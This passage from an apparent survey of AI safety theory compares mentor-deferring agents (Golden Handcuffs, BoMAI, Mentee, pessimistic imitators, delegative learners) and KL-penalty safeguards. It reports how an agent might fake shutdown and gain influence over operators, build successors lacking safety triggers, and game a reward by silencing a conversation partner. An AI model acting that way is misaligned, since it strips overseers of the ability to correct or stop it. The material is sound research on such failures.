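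Corollary 6 also implies a minimum, which matters because an upper limit might be far too generous. Take the trivial event "the agent's body carries out an action", whoever chose it. This happens at every step, so its $n$th occurrence is step $n$. The agent cannot act for itself at step $n$ until $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L\cdot2^{-K-C}$, where $K$ is the description length of this trivial event. If the designers make $L$ just large enough to guard against a disaster whose description is 30 bits longer than the trivial event's, the mentors must choose all of the first 2.4 million actions. If it is 100 bits longer, they must choose more than the first $10^{26}$. The unknown constant $C$ cancels out of this calculation, so a convenient programming language would not remove the exponential growth in the number of actions the mentors must choose.

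The guarantee is therefore practical only for very simple events, as is Cohen and Hutter's, whose $1-\beta$ has to halve with each extra bit.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that real rewards are never negative. The agent's shortfall at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds its own, or 0 if the agent does better. The expected sum of squared shortfalls over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$. The expected number of steps on which the shortfall exceeds any fixed margin therefore grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log^2 T$, a vanishing share of the total. The best mentor here is the best of those the agent has a reasonable chance of picking, since it cannot learn much from one it almost never tries.

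The proof starts from the standard result that, over a Bayesian agent's life, the squared errors in its forecasts of its own future add up to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ in expectation. The agent might hand over to any of its mentors at any moment, so a serious error about a mentor also causes an error about its own future, scaled down by the chance that the agent starts a stretch with that mentor. Since the total error is limited, the agent eventually judges its mentors about as well as it judges itself. It could then follow a mentor's policy if that looked best, so it cannot keep doing much worse than a mentor.

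An agent learns much faster if it defers to the mentor for a whole stretch of steps at a time. Cohen and Hutter's agent decides separately at each step whether to defer. If its chance of deferring stayed at 1 per cent, the probability of 23 mentor steps in a row would be $10^{-46}$. At the millionth step, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a 1 per cent chance of starting a 23-step stretch.

The exponents come from a compromise. If the chance of starting a stretch fell as $t^{-a}$, the stretches would take up about $T^{1-a}$ steps, while errors about the mentors could cause a loss of up to about $T^{2a}$. A larger $a$ reduces the first figure and raises the second. At $a = 1/3$, both are about $T^{2/3}$.

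Unlike the pessimist, which planned a bet and then postponed it forever, an expected-value maximiser also has no reason to keep abandoning its plans. With a fixed discount factor, a plan that has the highest expected value today will still have the highest expected value tomorrow, after the agent has updated on what it saw. Only the mentors interrupt the plan, and the proof bounds how much value the agent loses to those interruptions.

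The rate improves on the 2020 results, but the constants are enormous. With one mentor and the earlier figures of $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$, the theorem limits the sum of squared shortfalls to roughly 284 million times $T^{2/3}$. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed $T$, and the theorem adds nothing to that limit until about $2\times10^{25}$ steps have passed. The agent may do far better in practice, but the proof does not show it.

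Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as sublinear regret. But like Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 6, it compares values starting from the agent's own history, so it does not count the loss from a machine the agent has already wrecked.

### The two agents compared

| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its own plans | Lowest over a set of plausible world-models | Average over all world-models, some of which predict $-L$ |
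| Setting for caution | $\beta$, close to 1 | $L$, large |
| Asks for safety when | Every policy has pessimistic value 0 | No policy has an expected value above $-1$ |
| Asks in order to learn when | A sampled value of following the mentor is high enough | A random draw with chance $t^{-1/3}$ succeeds |
| Mentors | One, whose policy it learns to predict | Several, whose policies it need not predict |
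| Performance | Matches the mentor in the limit, if it carries out its plans | Shortfalls on about $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ steps, up to logarithms |
| Safety deferrals | Finitely many | At most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ on average |
| Safety guarantee | Probability at least $1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$ | Certain if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |
| Events covered | Those a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory | Any that a program can recognise |

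The newer agent has stronger theorems but is harder to compute. Cohen and Hutter's agent at least has a slow approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee relies on a prior over all computable worlds, and no program can calculate the resulting expected values exactly or decide in every case whether the safety trigger holds. Ebtekar and Cohen note that one could restrict the prior to events a program can recognise quickly, as in the 2020 design, but the result would still be very slow.

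Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful about neural networks. Some recent work attributes the success of these networks to how well they approximate prediction with a universal prior. If that is right, existing training methods might produce something close to Golden Handcuffs. But a trained network would have to reliably assign small, nonzero probabilities to disasters that never appear in its data, and the proofs don't guarantee that it would. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of $L$ makes both performance and safety acceptable.

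### Shutdown and successors

The agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over, so it sees no benefit in preventing a takeover. Other researchers have proposed a similar approach for off switches, in which an agent plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that such an agent may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It then has a reason to pretend to shut down when they press it, and perhaps to gain influence over them so that it no longer has to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but do not prove, that their own design is more robust, because its trigger is internal and a mentor can take over without anyone having to notice a problem and press a button.

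A takeover may also come too late if the agent has already built a successor that lacks the safety trigger. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open.

This is an old concern in work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates a 2015 requirement that any sub-agents or successors an agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. The paper extends its guarantee to agents that copy themselves. The guarantee limits the probability of a safety violation if the agents' learning and planning errors are small enough. Unlike the Golden Handcuffs agent, the paper's agents have explicit values that favour obeying shutdown commands.

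*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing the agent's incentives. An agent may avoid building correctable successors because correcting them could reduce its reward. To remove that disincentive, the proposal lets the agent reject updates to its successors as well as to itself. It then penalises the agent for building successors that are not correctable. The analysis assumes a known set of actions that create such successors. Golden Handcuffs is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to list the dangers, so designers who could list those actions in advance would need it less.

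Corollary 6 gives some protection without a list. If no mentor has ever launched a program that acts on its own, and $L$ is large enough, the agent will not be the first to do so. But mentors who work with computers launch programs constantly, so the agent would have to distinguish a dangerous successor from ordinary software. Describing that difference could easily take hundreds of bits.

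## Other rules for deciding when to ask

Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor when following the mentor might bring more reward. The Golden Handcuffs agent asks at random, and also whenever all its own options look bad. Other researchers' rules depend on how much the agent would learn, how much its models of the mentor disagree, or how unfamiliar the situation is. The rule affects how often the agent asks, what the mentor has to be good at, and whether the agent can do better than its mentor.

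### Asking in order to learn

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which works in episodes of fixed length. In each episode, BoMAI either carries out its own plan or lets a human mentor choose every action. Its own plan maximises the reward in that episode according to its most probable world-model. It defers with probability

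$$\min\{1,\;\eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. IG is the expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects its posterior to move if the mentor takes over. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each hypothesis's new and old probability, and averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights.

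Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one episode with the mentor would show which is true. The expected gain is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and with $\eta = 0.1$ BoMAI defers 7 per cent of the time. Once BoMAI is 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain is 0.056 and the probability of deferring drops to 0.6 per cent.

BoMAI's hypotheses cover the mentor's policy as well as the world, so it may ask just to find out which of two equally good routes the mentor prefers. Cohen and Hutter's agent would have no reason to do this.

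The requests become rarer because there is only a limited amount to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove this by way of the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\eta H}{w(\mu)\,w'(\pi^m)},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of deferring in episode $i$ and $H$ is the entropy of the prior, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. In each episode, the agent expects to learn at least $p_i$ times what the mentor would teach it, and this product is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. Over its whole life, it cannot expect to learn more than $H$. If it starts with 100 equally likely combinations of world-model and mentor-model, $H$ is 4.6, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the right-hand side is 46. The mentor then handles, on average, at most about 6,800 of the first million episodes.

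In the long run, BoMAI gets at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to get far more, because it draws every possible conclusion from its observations and they suspect no human comes close to that. They suggest that, with enough data about cancer, the agent could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor were not particularly good at the subject. They present this as speculation, and no theorem supports it.

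BoMAI's safety comes mostly from its surroundings and short horizon, and little from its deferral rule. A human operator, who is not the mentor, sits with the computer in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, which is settled before anything leaves the room, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

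An agent that plans further ahead cannot rely on this arrangement. In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues present such an agent, called Mentee, which has no episodes and maximises expected reward over the long run. Deferring for a single step may teach it nothing if the mentor's approach pays off only after several steps. Mentee therefore considers stretches of every length $m$, and it defers with probability

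$$\sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,\mathrm{IG}_m(h_{<t-k})\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_m(h_{<t-k})$ is what the agent, $k$ steps ago, expected to learn from $m$ steps of mentoring. Looking back in this way gives the agent a chance to finish a stretch that it has begun. If a three-step stretch looks informative enough, it adds 1/36 to the chance of deferring at each of the three steps. The agent then completes the stretch with a probability of at least $1/36^3$, or about 1 in 47,000. That is tiny, but it is enough for a result about the limit, as long as such opportunities keep coming.

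A simpler agent might ask at random, less and less often. If it asks at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and some feature of the world appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will ask at those steps only once on average, even if it runs forever. It might therefore never learn what the mentor does there. The Golden Handcuffs agent also asks on a fixed schedule, but missing such rare steps doesn't break its guarantee, which covers only the share of steps on which it falls short.

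With probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to 0 and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Like the pessimistic agent's performance result, this result doesn't count past mistakes. Mentee also lacks the pessimistic agent's separate safety guarantee. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts for itself, it simply maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could destroy itself by generalising badly.

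One experiment tested an approximate version of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of $-30$ forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred on about 6.7 per cent of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful just by knowing what to avoid, though a mentor that otherwise moves at random is not very difficult to beat.

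### Asking when models of the mentor disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do without rewards altogether. Their agent only tries to act as its mentor would, and it asks when it is unsure what that is. Earlier theory on imitation covered only worlds that restart, such as a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. This agent has to learn in a world that never restarts. It takes three steps each time it acts:

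1. It ranks its mentor-models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if the model's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the mentor with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose the agent has three mentor-models, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.2$. It keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total of 1.

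| | Left | Right | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.6) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent acts alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. It never stops on its own initiative, since model B implies that the mentor never would.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent inspired this design, but this agent is pessimistic about the mentor instead of the world. As long as the true mentor-model is in the set, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. The probability that the true model always stays in the set is at least $1-\alpha/w'(\pi^m)$. So if $\alpha$ is a hundredth of the true model's prior, the chance that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do is at least 99 per cent. The pessimistic agent has a similar guarantee, but its $\beta$ must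 be higher when the forbidden actions take a longer program to recognise, whereas the imitator's $\alpha$ does not depend on the length of that program. The disadvantage of the imitator is that it has no prospect of surpassing its mentor.

The probability of asking, $\theta_t$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w'(\pi^m)}+12\Big),$$

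where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. This limits the expected number of requests in the first $N$ steps to some constant times $N^{2/3}$. The constant is very large, though. With two actions, a prior of 0.01 for the true model and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is $4.8\times10^{15}$. Since $\theta_t$ is at most 1, the bound says nothing until the agent has taken that many steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and are unsure whether anyone can improve it.

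In a simulation, the agent asked for help far less often than the bound allows. It stood in for a travel agency employee who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had 531,441 models of her habits. A client would quit after concluding that someone was not choosing according to their taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client ever quit, and the agent asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run. If all the models started with equal probability, the theorem's limit for this example would be about $2\times10^{50}$. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the employee still made about 4 per cent of the recommendations. The true model was among the 531,441, which made the task easier than imitating a real person.

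Actions that the mentor takes only occasionally are harder to control. If model A is correct in the example above, the mentor turns right with probability 0.2. The agent turns right by itself with probability 0.2, and it also asks with probability 0.3, after which the mentor may turn right. The total probability of a right turn is therefore $0.2 + 0.3\times0.2 = 0.26$. At each step, this total is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's own probability, but these factors multiply over time.

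The paper's final theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of any bad event over $t$ steps, based on how likely the event would be if the mentor acted throughout. With the same figures as before and $t = 1{,}000$, this limit is below 1 only for events that would have a probability of less than about 1 in $10^{7{,}000{,}000}$ with the mentor acting. In practice, then, the theory protects against things the mentor would never do but guarantees little about things the mentor would do very rarely.

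### Asking before doing what an advisor might avoid

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, sets a stricter standard. She compares the agent with the best possible policy, starting from the first step, so a trap counts against the agent forever. The Heaven or Hell problem rules out a good result by this standard for an agent on its own, so Kosoy lets it delegate actions to an advisor. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent has $N$ hypotheses. Each one pairs a possible world with a policy that the advisor might follow there. The advisor must be "sane", which has two parts:

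- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap, meaning one that permanently lowers the reward available in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some $\varepsilon$.

At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. It delegates an action to the advisor if at least one remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise even a very improbable hypothesis that made an action look dangerous would keep it delegating.

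In the factory, one hypothesis might be that the new scheme wrecks the machine. A sane advisor would never use the scheme in that world, so the agent delegates instead of trying it. If the advisor then uses the scheme, the agent can immediately reject the hypothesis. If the scheme were safe and optimal, and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the advisor would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it 44 times in a row. By watching the advisor repeatedly avoid the scheme, the agent can therefore become almost certain that it is a trap without anyone trying it. Cohen and Hutter's agent could not learn this, because it does not treat its mentor's choices as evidence about the world.

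The results depend on how far ahead the agent looks, about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With suitable settings, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as the three-quarters power of this horizon, and the bound on delegations grows as the one-quarter power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth.

The number of hypotheses strongly affects Kosoy's bound. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a value of 10 for the quantity that reflects the loss from recoverable errors, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only if the horizon exceeds about $6\times10^{18}$ steps. This calculation leaves out a constant that the paper does not specify.

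An agent of this kind can do much better than its advisor. An advisor who picks at random among ten harmless actions, one of which is optimal, counts as sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The agent would learn to choose the best of the ten, whereas always delegating would leave it no better than random.

Avoiding every trap is much harder for a human advisor than occasionally doing something optimal. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxed a previous requirement that the advisor's most likely action be optimal. It also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are no longer reliable. But Kosoy conceded that the relaxed requirement was still unrealistic for people. She was interested in using AI to prevent catastrophes, and an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe needs little such help.

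### Asking in unfamiliar states

If a world has finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about every one. But real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent has to judge which earlier answers still apply. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that judges earlier situations by their distance from the current one. At each step, the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers, and its action avoids catastrophe with some probability. The product of these probabilities is its chance of surviving to the end. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

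The main assumption, called local generalization, is that an answer that is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance $s$ from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L\cdot s$, for some constant $L$. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

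Even with this assumption, no agent can always succeed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps, there are problems in which its chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They construct such a problem by representing situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The mentor knows which is which, but an answer about one section gives no information about any other.

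Suppose $L = 1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

The risk of a mistake depends on the size of the sections. With a million sections, local generalization would limit the average risk to 1 in 4 million, and the agent would survive about 88 per cent of the time. The proof therefore uses more sections than the agent has requests but fewer than it has steps.

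The example is so hard because the mentor's answers form no pattern. The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of policies of the form "slow down above some temperature" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy slows down at the lower of two temperatures but not at the higher. If the class is only known to have a finite VC dimension, the results also require that the environment not concentrate too heavily on a few difficult situations. This second condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

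Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to 0 as the planned number of steps grows. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from survival to reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Their agent combines two reasons for asking:

1. A standard learning program predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
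2. The agent looks for a stored state, close to the present one, in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none within a distance $\varepsilon$, it asks and does what the mentor says.
3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. On a small share of steps, chosen at random, it also asks in order to improve its predictions.

The random requests keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Suppose one number describes each state, the agent plans for $10^8$ steps, and $L$ and the VC dimension are both 1. The paper's settings are then $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and about a million random requests. If we ignore constants and assume that the environment spreads its states evenly, the agent makes about 1,500 mistakes. Each one adds at most $10^{-4}$ to the chance of leaving the path the mentor would have taken, so together they add at most about 0.15. Even if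 leaving that path means losing all later reward, the agent loses at most about 15 per cent of its reward on average.

This figure includes the full loss from an early crash. Over $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is slower than $T$. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such bound on its regret relative to the mentor.

But the rate becomes very slow as $n$ increases, because the agent has to ask about points throughout an $n$-dimensional space. Ignoring constants again, requests fall to 1 per cent of all steps after $10^8$ steps if $n$ is 1, $10^{12}$ if $n$ is 2 and $10^{44}$ if $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could reduce the number of requests considerably.

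Local generalization also excludes many of the worlds that make Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, those where a tiny change from a familiar state could end all reward forever. An agent that relies on this assumption can therefore stop asking about situations that are new but similar to old ones. This is dangerous if the measure of distance between situations leaves out something important. If it ignored how full a tank was, for example, opening a valve with the tank full would look the same as opening it with the tank empty. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody knows how to build.

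### Staying close to the mentor without asking

An agent could also learn a model of its mentor in advance and stay close to it, without ever asking for help. Language model developers have often used a method like this. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. In their 2025 work on imitation, Cohen and colleagues show how this safeguard can fail.

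The penalty is again a KL divergence. For each action, it takes the ratio of the agent's probability to the original model's, and it averages the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's behaviour. If the agent always does something that the original model would do with probability $p$, the penalty is $\ln(1/p)$, measured in units called nats. A total limit of 10 nats therefore allows any behaviour that the original model would show at least once in 22,026 tries, and a limit of 20 nats allows any that it would show at least once in 485 million.

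This would be reassuring if the original model were the trusted person, but it is only an imitation, which has to give some probability to actions it cannot rule out. Suppose the human would never press the red button, while the imitation gives pressing it a probability of 0.1 per cent. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation receives no penalty, although its divergence from the human is infinite. Training an imitation ensures only that whatever the human does is reasonably likely under the imitation. Safety also requires that whatever the imitation does is reasonably likely for the human, which training does not ensure.

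The twin hypothesis that Cohen and colleagues use, a person who pursues reward by any means after some unprecedented event, makes this worse. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer than the ordinary model's, then acting like the twin after the event adds at most $\Delta\ln2$ nats of KL divergence, however long the agent continues. For 100 extra bits, that is about 69 nats. A tight limit on the total over the agent's whole life might therefore still prevent this behavior, but a limit that grows with every token (a word or part of a word) would not. At 0.1 nats per token, the limit would reach that level after about 693 tokens.

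Other measures of closeness can be worse than the KL penalty, which at least rules out any action to which the imitation gives zero probability. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 1 per cent on this distance lets the agent give up to 1 per cent probability to something the trusted person would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the agent's reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

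An experiment tested these ideas by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model that was then close to the state of the art, played the student and also served as the original model. After each of the student's replies, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent had a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and its design prevented it from exceeding this.

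With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, but it used so few tokens that many more replies fitted into the conversation. The agent incurred most of the penalty at the start. Once the conversation was silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the penalty. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget the same way but could not always keep the student silent.

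Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of conversations. The figures show how often it rated the first teacher's behaviour as better, or as more complex and unpredictable.

| Comparison | Better | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | 84.7 per cent | 71.0 per cent |
| Original model against 20 nats | 88.7 per cent | 96.0 per cent |
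| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3 per cent | 85.7 per cent |

In longer conversations, where the same budget had to cover more tokens, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data contained a teacher who kept saying nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real human behaviour than its budget suggested, but they did not measure this.

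The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent switched to a simple behaviour that people would rarely show and incurred the penalty for switching only once. It does not test whether seeking reward in general is such a behaviour, because silence happened to be simple for this reward. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. The sample was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward.

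They propose using the pessimistic imitator as the model to stay close to. In the earlier example, suppose that model B is correct and the mentor never stops. An ordinary Bayesian imitation would give stopping a probability of at least 6 per cent, because model A has a weight of 0.6 and gives it 10 per cent. Stopping with certainty would then use at most 2.8 nats of the agent's budget. The pessimistic imitator gives stopping a probability of 0, so no finite budget would allow the agent to stop. More generally, as long as the true mentor-model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. Any agent that stays within a given distance of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the mentor.

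With this repair, the agent again needs a way to ask for help. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities can add up to much less than 1, which may leave no policy within the budget. If so, the agent should refuse to act and preferably ask for help. The bound on the imitator's requests applies only if it asks with exactly the leftover probability. An agent that used a different rule for refusing would need its own proof. Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best, since an agent that must stay close to human behavior cannot do everything a superhuman agent could.

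### The rules compared

The table gives the order of growth in the number of requests and leaves out constants.

| Agent | Environments | What the mentor must do | Performance measure | Requests for help | Can it surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | Any in its model class, divided into episodes | Follow a policy among the agent's mentor-models | Mentor's reward per episode, in the limit | At most $\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ episodes | Yes, though no theorem says by how much |
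| Mentee | Any computable one, without resets | The same, and explore safely | Mentor's value from the agent's own history, in the limit | Probability goes to 0, at no known rate | Yes, as it did in the grid |
| Imitation learner | Any, without resets | Follow a policy among the agent's mentor-models | Similarity to the mentor's behaviour | At most $N^{2/3}$ in $N$ steps | No |
| Delegative reinforcement learner | Finitely many possible worlds with finitely many states | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Best possible policy from the start | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | Yes, it approaches the best policy |
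| Distance-based agent of 2025 | Infinitely many states, with similar answers for similar states | Follow a policy from a known, learnable class | Mentor's total reward from the same start | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in $T$ steps | Not by design, since it never uses rewards |
| Agent that stays close to a Bayesian imitator | Any computable one | Provide examples of safe behaviour | Reward within a KL budget | None | Yes, but possibly by unsafe means |
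| Agent that stays close to a pessimistic imitator | Any computable one | Provide examples, and help when the agent refuses to act | Reward within a KL budget that also holds for the true mentor | No bound proved | Yes, within the budget |

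## Does worst-case choice lose to maximising expected value?

In the factory example, with $\beta = 0.95$, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps to the routine, which is worth 0.6. It refuses the new scheme because a world-model to which it assigns 7 per cent probability predicts that the scheme will wreck the machine. The scheme's expected value is $0.93 \times 0.95 \approx 0.88$, so an expected-value maximiser would take it, and would do so as long as that model's probability was below about 37 per cent.

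Critics of worst-case choice can build a general charge from cases like this:

1. Once a world-model is in the agent's set, its probability no longer matters.
2. The agent therefore refuses plans that are good on average, even by its own beliefs.
3. Over many choices, or in competition, an agent that refuses good gambles falls behind one that takes them.

Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores probabilities within its set. If $\nu_3$ keeps its 3 per cent, the agent refuses the scheme whenever the harmful model has a probability above 3 per cent. It gives up expected value as a result, because no agent can beat an expected-value maximiser on the maximiser's own average. Whether that average is worth maximising, and whether the losses accumulate, remain open questions.

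They add up quickly if the gambles are independent. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 factories, and the scheme has a separate 7 per cent chance of wrecking the machine in each. Using the scheme everywhere earns about 884 units of value, while using the routine everywhere earns 600. The scheme has a negligible chance of earning less than the routine.

But a world-model is a hypothesis about how the world works, so it is usually true in all the factories or in none. If $\nu_2$ is true, the scheme wrecks every machine. If the firm uses the scheme in every factory at once, it earns 950 with probability 93 per cent and nothing with probability 7 per cent, however many factories it has. Testing the scheme in one factory first raises the expected total to about 925, but an agent with one irreplaceable machine does not have that option. The charge is therefore strongest where mistakes are independent or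 an agent can recover from them, which is also where designers least need a pessimistic agent.

### Building the caution into the average

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that a good reason for taking a minimum can also be used to improve the average. He discusses an AI that is unsure which goals are right, but the same argument applies to uncertainty about the world. If someone defends the minimum because averaging would lead to disaster in certain cases, they can estimate how bad the disaster would be and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include those estimates in the average. The improved average guards against the disaster and can still weigh that protection against other gains.

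Maximising the minimum leaves out this weighing, and Armstrong points out that it can therefore go badly wrong. If something that may be essential has already failed, the agent will sacrifice almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of restoring it. Cohen and Hutter's rule has a similar weakness. Suppose one plan is worth 0.95 in a world-model with 99 per cent probability and 0 in another with 1 per cent, while a second plan is worth 0.001 in both. With $\beta = 0.995$, the agent would itself choose the second plan, although the first is worth about 940 times as much on average.

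Armstrong says his argument is not fully proven. He admits he built his average with some care and his minimum crudely, and that a carefully built minimum would look much like the average. He also accepts that people may be too biased to put all their preferences into an average, in which case a minimum might be safer in practice, though he doubts it. The Golden Handcuffs agent supports his view, because its caution comes from an average that includes very large losses.

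Still, a pessimist makes some choices that an expected-value maximiser never would. Suppose an agent has two world-models and three options. One bet pays 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, another pays the reverse, and the third option pays 0.4 for certain. A pessimist with both models in its set takes the 0.4. An expected-value maximiser never does, because at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, whatever probabilities it assigns to the two worlds. Armstrong's claim therefore has to be that refusing both bets is a mistake.

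A comment on his post describes a case where worst-case reasoning seems right. A driver must cross ground where an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. The driver can't predict where they are but knows the opponent wants to hit the vehicle. The commenter suggests working out the worst placement for the driver, since the opponent will have chosen it, and randomising the route to limit the damage.

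An opponent can mine one of two roads, and the mine works 80 per cent of the time. A driver who thinks both roads are equally likely to be mined has no reason to prefer either, and might always take the first. An opponent who notices this will mine that road and hit the vehicle 80 per cent of the time. If the driver tosses a coin instead, the opponent will hit the vehicle only 40 per cent of the time. Maximising expected value alone permits the coin toss but gives no reason for it, whereas planning for the worst case does.

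The reply is convincing when somebody is choosing the unknowns to harm the agent, as an attacker might, but the laws governing a factory machine do not respond to the agent's plans. An imaginary opponent can still be useful for testing a plan. In the online summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen suggests that a practical version of the agent might use an adversary that searches, for each plan, for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. This would find flaws in a plan without assuming that the world is hostile, although it would not show how much weight each flaw deserves.

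### When more reward is not what the designers want

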